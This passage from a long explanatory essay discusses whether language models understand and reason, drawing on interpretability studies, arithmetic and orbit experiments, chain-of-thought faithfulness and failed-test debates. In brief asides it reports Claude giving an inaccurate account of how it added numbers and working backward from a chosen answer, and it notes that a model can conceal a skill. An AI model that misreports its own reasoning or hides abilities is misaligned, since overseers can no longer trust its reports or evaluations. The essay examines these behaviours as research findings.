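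With more data, though, what the models had learned about the board did carry over to a new task. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which color had more discs. A transformer that had first been trained to predict moves got about 96 percent right, compared with about 75 percent for the same kind of transformer without that earlier training.

### Intermediate steps and planned rhymes

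Othello networks are very different from commercial chatbots. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things, so the team built a substitute model with 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. They traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by intervening in Claude itself.

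In one test, researchers had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, which may have come from a memorized association between the two cities. The diagram showed such a shortcut, but also a route with an intermediate step, in which Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered Sacramento. Dallas was still in the prompt, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer.

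The team also studied rhyme. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. They could change the word that ended the line by suppressing these features at the line break and activating one for "green". Making the same change at any other point had no effect.

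A system that writes one token at a time can therefore still represent a word it will write several words later. Training on prediction could teach this. A poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to fit, so a network that anticipates the rhyme will predict those words better.

Lindsey and colleagues report that they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published their successful examples, and even for those, their diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their study shows that Claude sometimes works through intermediate steps, but not how often.

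### Counting characters in a line

In another study, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude predicts line breaks in text where the lines have a roughly fixed length. Associations between words are little help, because the same word may end one line and fall in the middle of the next. Claude has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the usual line length. It receives tokens instead of letters, so it must have learned how long each token is.

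In Scott Alexander's simplified account in Astral Codex Ten, Claude represents the character count as a position on a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the expected line length by rotating such curves. This takes fewer features than having one for each possible count, which would require 100 for a 100-character line, and it is more precise than a single feature that grows with the count. For a human parallel, Alexander cites research on brain cells that help people keep track of where they are. The activity of these cells forms doughnut-like shapes in many dimensions, which people don't notice as they walk around.

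Claude developed a mechanism for counting characters during training because it improved predictions. The task is simple enough for a typewriter, which rings a bell near the end of a line, but someone had to design the typewriter's mechanism. Claude's running count contradicts premise 2 on a small scale, since a count of characters is not a pattern among words.

### Arithmetic with many partial rules

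The same team also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the total, while another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying. *how a llm thinks*, a blog post about the study, cites this mismatch as a sign that the model lacks insight into its own processes.

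In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined arithmetic more closely in four openly available models, the largest with 70 billion adjustable numbers. Their main example is 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, one neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each has a small effect, and together they usually make the right answer, here 158, the most probable. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

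For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers did most of this computation, and 91 percent of them fitted a pattern people could recognize. To confirm that the model used these rules, the researchers disabled the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems.

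This counts against Gwern's prediction that networks would switch from memorized sums to a general method. Small networks trained on artificial tasks do sometimes make such a switch, which is called grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation. For a long time the network had seemed only to memorize, but then it began to solve problems it had never seen. But when Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during its training, they found that rules of thumb built up gradually, with no sign of a switch.

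Partial rules still differ greatly from a memorized table. Among whole numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 different subtractions have an answer between 150 and 180, and a single neuron responds to that whole pattern. Rules can also combine to give an exact answer. If one rule limits the answer to between 150 and 159 and another limits its last digit to 8, the answer must be 158, whether or not the problem appeared in the training text.

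The method works only if the rules' combined support favors the right answer. On problems the model got wrong, plenty of rules applied, but on average they gave the right answer slightly less support than on problems it got right. A person who carries out the school method correctly doesn't have this problem.

The study covers only answers that a model gives immediately, without writing out its working, which can let it add one column at a time. It also uses only numbers small enough to be single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the method taught in school depends on having separate digits, so models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently.

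### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

An experiment by Vafa and colleagues is harder for enthusiasts to explain. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

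F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this law, it should need very little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions of the rest were poor.

They also trained it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. From five samples of the network's predictions, the program found five different laws, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a much simpler learning method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

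The network had learned to predict how planets move without learning what causes the motion. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this in *From Kepler to Newton*.

One was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network treated neighboring bins as no more related than distant ones, and it never fully learned their order. The trained network represented a circular orbit as four blurry clouds of points, and it's hard to discover a law about distance without a reliable representation of position.

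The other was that the network could see so much of each orbit. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, a single planet with ordinary numerical coordinates. Then they varied how many past positions the network could see, and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity. A score of 1 means that the probe could read the quantity perfectly:

| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
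|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The difference makes sense mathematically. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is now its position at time t, and a(t) is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only the last two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, so it has to work that out. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues found that this also predicts better, because noise in any one position matters less.

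They used probes without interventions, which showed that the network contained information about force but not that it used it. The formula is the main reason to think it did. Still, their result explains the earlier failure well. Training favored whatever predicted best from the available data, and for these orbits that was geometry. Premise 5 should therefore be qualified. A network trained to predict learns about the process behind its data only as far as this improves its predictions, and a shallower description may sometimes predict better.

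Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet, with a number beside ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so they failed to recognize that it applied. These models are from 2025, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

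### Whether any of this is understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to fit these findings together. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing, "state-of-the-world" understanding means connecting facts and tracking how they change, and principled understanding means finding a rule that unifies many facts.

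Beckmann and Queloz's example of a concept is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When Anthropic's researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum activation, Claude told users that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz see this as evidence that the feature plays a causal role in what Claude writes, which some philosophers require of a real representation.

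The California experiment is better evidence because, to answer Sacramento, the model had to combine the activated California feature correctly with the request for a capital. Turning up a feature and getting more talk about bridges would also happen if the feature only made certain words more likely. The Othello edits are better evidence for the same reason, since changing one disc changed which other squares the network treated as legal.

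There is fairly strong evidence that models learn concepts and track a changing situation, but weaker evidence that they learn principles. Grokking is good evidence that small networks can find principles, but the larger models did arithmetic with partial rules, and the first orbit network found no law.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that viewing models as mere imitators is "increasingly untenable", but that models still use simple shortcuts alongside the better mechanisms. They recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task. That approach fits the evidence much better than Harper's blanket denial. Users still have reason to be cautious, because a correct answer may have come from a shortcut that fails on the next question.

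### Written reasoning and the work behind it

The long chains of thought that reasoning models write may not record what happens inside them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay, reports several experiments that provide evidence for this. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by some open models had minimal effect on the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In a 2024 study at New York University, strings of dots sometimes worked as well as words.

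Kambhampati suspects that the models do something between matching patterns and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". On this view, the intermediate text a model writes before answering helps it find a suitable answer, much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory. His group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), argues that calling this text "thinking" is wishful.

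They are right that the text is an unreliable record. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is an example, and planning ahead can make the text even less reliable. A comment under *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research, describes a case in which Claude settled on the number a calculation should reach and then found steps that led to it.

But a model may have reasoned even if its written steps are an unreliable record of how. Dots carry no information about the problem, so if they help, the useful computation must happen in the network's layers while it processes them. Dots also can't store intermediate results, which a model following a ball through 1,000 swaps needs to store somewhere. Written steps probably help the model solve some problems and contribute very little on others.

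Retrieval also explains new mathematics poorly. Quanta Magazine mentions an open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in May 2026, and no one had written a solution that the model could have retrieved. Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieved individual steps and combined them. But mathematicians do this too, and much of the difficulty of a proof is choosing steps that fit together.

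Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that a well-known set of negative results from Apple came from a training quirk that newer models don't have. He also thinks studying what models can do is more productive than arguing about how they do it. That may be enough for a proof, which people can check, but when they can't check an answer, the method matters because it's the main evidence about whether the next answer will also be right.

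### What small models can show about large ones

Experiments on small networks can disprove general claims. The Othello network shows that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of what underlies them, and the orbit network shows that accurate prediction doesn't always produce one. Neither experiment measures how often large language models form such a model or predict accurately without one.

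Conditions in the Othello experiment were also unusually favorable. The network trained on about a billion tokens about a single world of 64 squares, with every move recorded and no mistakes. Ordinary text never describes anything so completely. On the other hand, the orbit network trained only on coordinates, while a large language model's training text includes Newton's law, thousands of worked examples and many students' questions about them. A language model can therefore easily learn from text some things that are hard to discover from raw data.

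Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones, whose workings are trade secrets. Successes may not carry over either. In a small network, researchers can check every square of the board, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku they could follow only some of the steps behind some of the answers.

### Whether human reasoning would pass

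People would fail several of these tests. Kepler published his first two laws of planetary motion in 1609, and Newton published the law of gravitation in 1687. For the 78 years between, the best astronomers in Europe could describe orbits as ellipses without knowing that law, much like the network that fitted ellipses, and nobody concludes that they couldn't think. Even people who have studied physics don't always use it. In experiments around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a curved path, although the ball would travel straight.

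People's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair farthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality. Many people also check a sum roughly the way Claude adds, by estimating the total and looking at the last digit.

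People put their knowledge to use more readily than these models do. Someone who knows the school method can use it on numbers of any length, given enough paper. A physicist who saw a list of planetary positions with unexplained numbers beside them would probably think of gravity before long, while three of the best models of 2025 mostly did not. But taking shortcuts and misreporting one's own reasoning don't prove that a system doesn't think, because people do both.

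## Why failed tests rarely prove that a model lacks an ability

Three reasoning models failed to recognize gravity in a list of numbers, but that doesn't prove they couldn't have done it. Critics of AI often see a model fail a task and conclude that language models can't do tasks of that kind. In July 2020, soon after OpenAI began letting outsiders try GPT-3, Gwern wrote on Twitter: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means having the model generate text. GPT-3 had often failed at Gwern's own requests, and nearly every time a different prompt or different settings eventually worked.

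The same asymmetry holds for people. One recording of your neighbor chatting in Hungarian shows that she speaks it, but even a hundred recordings of her speaking English don't show that she can't speak Hungarian, unless someone was addressing her in Hungarian and she had a reason to answer.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between competence and performance. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well by cheating, without being competent, or be competent but panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models nearly always apply the distinction only to successes, doubting that these show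 competence while treating failures as evidence that it is missing.

### GPT-3 and nonsense questions

In the 2020 post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it answered one. When he asked how to sporgle a morgle, it answered that you do it by using a sporgle. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to say that a question was nonsense or how to say "I don't know."

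Nick Cammarata of OpenAI thought the fault lay in the prompt, since GPT-3 was only predicting what the AI in the conversation would say. Cammarata added two examples and an introduction saying that the AI was brilliant and would reply "yo be real" to nonsense. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti tried a longer version of this prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the sensible questions it rejected were about things it couldn't have learned, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

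Some of the other mistakes suggest that GPT-3 was using a cruder method. It at first dismissed a question about how a hard drive works as nonsense, apparently because both of the examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed that. But one nonsense example mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 kept rejecting every sensible question about rainbows in Hawaii.

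The argument resumed in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published similar nonsense questions in The Economist and found a "mind-boggling hollowness" in GPT-3's answers. A LessWrong user called rictic replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* that GPT-3 could often identify nonsense if the prompt told it to. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that it was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. When he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, GPT-3 treated this meaningful question as nonsense. When he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, it answered that it didn't know. Davis judged that GPT-3 identified nonsense better than chance, but not reliably.

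A commenter under rictic's post raised a better objection, that the instruction made the test much easier. Someone who expects one question in 10,000 to be nonsense would need evidence about 40,000 times more likely to come from a nonsense question than from a sensible one to become 80 percent confident that a question is nonsense. Once the prompt includes a warning about nonsense questions, that person might expect one in three to be nonsense, and the evidence would need to be only eight times more likely to come from a nonsense question.

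The new prompt showed only that GPT-3 could separate most nonsense from most sense after a warning. Lacker was therefore wrong that it couldn't call a question nonsense, but it still hadn't identified nonsense without a warning, which was a fair thing to test. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, commenters reported that it handled the questions without any warning.

### Tasks that researchers chose because models failed them

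Researchers assembled BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, to find the limits of language models. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of the hardest. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they kept only tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater.

Those models had been answering directly. Suzgun and colleagues added worked examples with intermediate steps to the prompt, so that the models would write out steps too. Google's PaLM then beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. In one task, "Web of Lies", a model has to work out whether someone is telling the truth from what others say about them. When PaLM answered directly, it was right about half the time, the same as guessing, and larger versions did no better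 than small ones. When it wrote out steps, its accuracy rose with model size to nearly 100 percent.

Nobody had retrained the models between the two tests. The worked examples more likely got the models to use an ability they already had than taught them the method on the spot, because *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that examples with logically invalid reasoning raised scores almost as much as valid ones.

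If accuracy stays flat as models grow, that doesn't prove bigger models won't help, because they may do better when they write out their steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) lists a flat line among the conditions in which written steps seem to help most, along with a large model and a task that takes several steps. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90 percent on the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025).

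Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one and kept raising the difficulty until two of Google's own models scored below 70 percent on every task. On the finished test, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8 percent and the best reasoning model 44.8 percent. Developers can use the low scores to decide where to work next, but the scores are weak evidence of a lasting limit because the designers had adjusted the questions until models failed.

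### How a capable model can fail

A model that favors the right answer can still give a wrong one when its output is sampled at random. Always picking the most probable token instead doesn't always help. If the answer is eight and a model gives a probability of 40 percent to "4", 35 percent to "8" and 25 percent to "eight", it puts 60 percent on the right answer but will print "4" every time. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a discussion from 2020, describes real cases like this, in which picking the most probable token always failed but generating several answers and ranking them nearly always worked. An early mistake also stays in the text, and the model then continues as someone who makes mistakes would.

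Tokenization causes failures that look absurd to people. A model can count the letters in "strawberry" only if it has learned how its tokens are spelled. Asking it to do this is a bit like asking someone to count the pen strokes in a word they have only heard. GPT-3 did arithmetic much better when users put commas in long numbers, because the commas changed how the digits were split into tokens.

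Many tests also require a skill they aren't meant to measure. Hu and Levy (2023) studied this for grammar in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To test whether a model has learned that "The keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, you can compare the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" as the next word, or you can show it the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, the two methods would always give the same result.

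In the six models that Hu and Levy tested, asking a model about a sentence often gave a different result from reading the probabilities it assigned to text. Reading the probabilities generally worked at least as well, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain prediction. Asking tests whether a model can answer questions about language, which many fluent speakers also do badly. Other researchers had asked GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical and concluded that it didn't understand even common words. Hu and Levy hold that failures on such questions can't settle whether a model has learned a rule.

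Comparisons with people can also understate a model's ability when the people get more help with the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

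A model may also run out of computation before it reaches the answer. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn, an experimental model that can run the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions it rated "jars" as more likely, and after more it rated the correct answer, "glow sticks", as more likely. Other failures occur when something else the model has learned interferes with the ability. In small networks that learn a form of addition, memorized answers can keep distorting the output after the network has found a general method, until further training removes them.

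A model can also conceal a skill, in which case its failures are no evidence that it lacks the skill.

### What ten failures are worth

Suppose you think it's equally likely that a model has some ability and that it doesn't. If it has the ability, it succeeds on 30 percent of attempts, and if not, it always fails. You try ten times and it fails ten times. A capable model fails ten independent attempts with probability

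0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

and a model without the ability does so with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability is now

0.028 / (0.028 + 1) ≈ 0.027

or about 3 percent. On these assumptions, failures are very good evidence of absence.

The assumption that the attempts are independent does most of the work here. If you used the same prompt ten times, and the prompt was misleading, all ten attempts share the flaw. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a flaw that makes even a capable model fail every time. A capable model then fails all ten attempts with probability

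0.4 + 0.6 × 0.028 ≈ 0.417

and the probability of ability falls only to 0.417/1.417, or about 29 percent. Another thousand attempts with the same prompt would barely help, because the figure can't go below 0.4/1.4, about 28.6 percent.

Changing the test helps much more than repeating it. If every version of the test has its own separate 40 percent chance of a flaw, the same ten failures lead to these results:

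| How the ten attempts are arranged | Probability of ability after ten failures |
|---|---|
| No chance of a flaw | 3% |
| Ten attempts on one version | 29% |
| Two attempts on each of five versions | 14% |
| One attempt on each of ten versions | 12% |

In practice, the versions are rarely so independent, because one person usually writes them all and may make the same mistake in each. The 30 and 40 percent figures are only illustrations. But a critic who reports that a model failed a hundred times should also say how many different ways it could have succeeded.

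Gwern's maxim is therefore too strong if "prove" means "give good evidence", since failures can make it very unlikely that a model has an ability. The other half of the maxim, that a success proves ability, holds for a long proof, which nobody writes by luck, but not for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a capable model gets such a question right 90 percent of the time and an incapable one guesses. If a model is equally likely to be either, one right answer raises the probability that it is capable from 50 percent to only 64 percent.

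### Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument from failed tests came from a team at Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, worried that models might have seen the questions in standard mathematics tests during training. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time, while a program checked every move:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help and never a larger disk on a smaller one.
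- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to change places.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World, in which you rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller reasoning model. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle.

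On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed on the hard ones. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, it mostly collapsed with three pairs of people, although the solution takes only 11 moves. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, leaving most of their token allowance unused. Giving the models an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

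### Why Tower of Hanoi gets long so quickly

Let T(n) be the smallest number of moves for n disks. The largest disk can't move until the other n − 1 disks are all on the spare peg, and putting them there takes at least T(n − 1) moves. The largest disk then moves once, and the others need another T(n − 1) moves to get back on top of it. So

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1

with T(0) = 0. Adding 1 to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1), so T(n) + 1 doubles with every disk, starting from 1. Therefore

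T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight, and 1,023 with ten. Each move stays easy to choose because a simple rule determines it, but the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk.

A small, steady rate of error would therefore look like a sudden collapse. This table gives the chance of writing the shortest solution without a slip:

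| Disks | Moves | If each move is right 99% of the time | If each move is right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

### The objections

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the results reflected the design of the experiments rather than the models' abilities. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the comment contains some errors, but one of its objections exposed a serious flaw. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

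Lawsen also pointed to the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, but the one for 13 takes roughly 82,000. Models had also stopped partway, with a note in the output that the pattern continued but the list would get too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

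Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and everything above 12 disks, and defended the rest. Their best reply is that the models made illegal moves early on. With ten disks, the first illegal move usually came within about the first 100 of 1,023, and with eight disks it came around move 40. The output limit doesn't explain these errors, because a model that stops early to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list. Lawsen's corrected version accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped before they had to, but that doesn't explain an illegal move either.

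The program for 15 disks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recursive solution to Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks. The program shows that the models knew the method, not that they could carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues compare allowing such programs to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. That comparison is reasonable if the exam tests working by hand. But being unable to write out 255 moves without a slip is much less interesting than being unable to reason.

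The finding in "The Illusion of Thinking" that models did no better when given an algorithm is also weaker than it looks. The prompt for Tower of Hanoi gave the standard algorithm, but the one for Checker Jumping gave an algorithm that tries every possible move and backs up at each dead end. Following that algorithm by hand means doing the whole search, so the models had little to gain from it.

### Replications and newer results

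*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, the researchers asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Success still fell as they added disks, and the model began to struggle at about eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking any rule.

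The results for River Crossing were very different. On puzzles that have a solution, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which can take up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. So the puzzle's difficulty did not come from the length of the solution, and the supposed collapse with larger groups came from including puzzles that had no solution.

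*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) returned to Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, gave language models a simple algorithm and asked for only a set number of opening moves. The disks were labeled in random order so that a model couldn't reproduce a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, as Apple's team had found, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors add up. The paper concludes that these accumulated errors, not a failure of reasoning, cause the collapse.

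Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random sampling as the cause by running R1 with it turned off, and R1 still failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at eight disks. But turning off sampling doesn't remove errors in the network's calculations. An error rate of 1 to 2.5 percent per move would roughly account for first mistakes between moves 40 and 100. They also found that Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which chance alone doesn't easily explain.

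If small errors are the problem, catching them one at a time should help. *LEAD* (2026) compares ways of doing this, including one where the model receives only the current position and returns a single move. Meyerson and colleagues took that approach to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They had a small OpenAI model propose each move several times and accepted a move once it led the alternatives by enough votes. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. This is evidence that the model could carry out the steps, but not that it can plan, because people had designed the procedure and supplied the strategy.

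Newer models working alone still have limits of this kind. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine families of puzzles and to models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and again finds failures that begin as the puzzles get larger. This matters if you plan to have a model carry out thousands of exact steps unchecked.

A model's failure to list all 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence that it can't reason, because few people could dictate them without a slip. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. We tend to take a machine's mistake as proof that it lacks an ability, even when we would excuse the same mistake in a person as a lapse.

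### Whether this makes claims of ability unfalsifiable

A critic can object that if every failure might be due to the prompt, nobody could ever refute a claim that a model has an ability.

The objection fails because a good excuse can be tested. If an obstacle caused a model's failure, the model should do better when researchers remove it. Lampinen gave models the same preparation as people, and the models caught up. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the excuse about output limits by asking for a few moves at a time. Gemini still had trouble with eight disks, so that excuse turned out to be mostly false.

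Some excuses for a model's failure are harder to check. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Models matched or beat the average person at these puzzles, but did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. That's plausible, but people have to keep track of positions too. This excuses the models only if counting is separate from drawing analogies, and the two sides could disagree about that even if they agreed on every score.

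Claims of ability also need limits on how much help the model may have, because any model can give the right answer if the prompt contains it. The claim that some prompt works is nearly impossible to refute, and we would learn little if it were true. It's better to make a claim that an afternoon of testing could refute, such as that a model will solve 80 percent of new problems of some type with a prompt fixed in advance, no worked solution to the same problem and at most 50,000 tokens.

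### What would support the claim that an ability is absent

Good evidence that a model lacks an ability starts with a serious attempt to get the model to show it. Several people should write prompts separately, sample each one many times, allow plenty of tokens, and include tools if the claim is about a system that has them. They should also check that the same set-up works on an easier version of the task. Apple's team did this check well. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, so it had understood the rules and the format, and a flaw in the set-up was much less likely to have affected every attempt. However, an easy version can't reveal a flaw that appears only in long answers.

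Further training is a stronger test. If a model already has most of an ability, a few examples should usually be enough to bring it out. Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit network further on some of the true forces, and it still predicted the rest badly. This is much better evidence that it lacked Newton's law than a failure to show the law without that training would have been. Success is harder to interpret, because long training may have taught the ability from scratch. The same problem arises with reinforcement learning and the base models that researchers sampled hundreds of times.

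Researchers can also look for the mechanism, as Millière and Rathkopf recommend. If a network adds numbers by rules of thumb that only work up to four digits, and nothing else in it handles larger numbers, then it fails on five digits because it lacks the ability, not because of how the question was worded. A theorem is stronger evidence where one applies, as with following the hidden ball through many swaps in a single pass. But each kind of evidence covers only the system examined. To show that AI is fundamentally incapable, a critic has to show that the next system will share the limit, and a failed test alone can't do that.

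Whoever makes a claim has to support it. Harper's "cannot, and will not" covers every language model that anyone will ever build, so it needs far more evidence than a collection of errors by one year's models. Piper's side must also support any claim that a particular model can do a particular thing, though one good demonstration may be enough. Someone who thinks neither side has proved its claim can withhold judgment.

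The stakes can also change who has to prove what. A hospital that wants to use a model for prescriptions needs evidence that it performs reliably, and the possibility that a better prompt might have produced the right dose isn't enough. A company that says its model can't help anyone break into a bank's computers is claiming that the model lacks an ability, so it should have to show that people tried hard to get that help and failed.

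### When a pass is misleading

Contaminated tests produce the opposite error. If the questions and answers were in the training text, a model can pass by remembering them.

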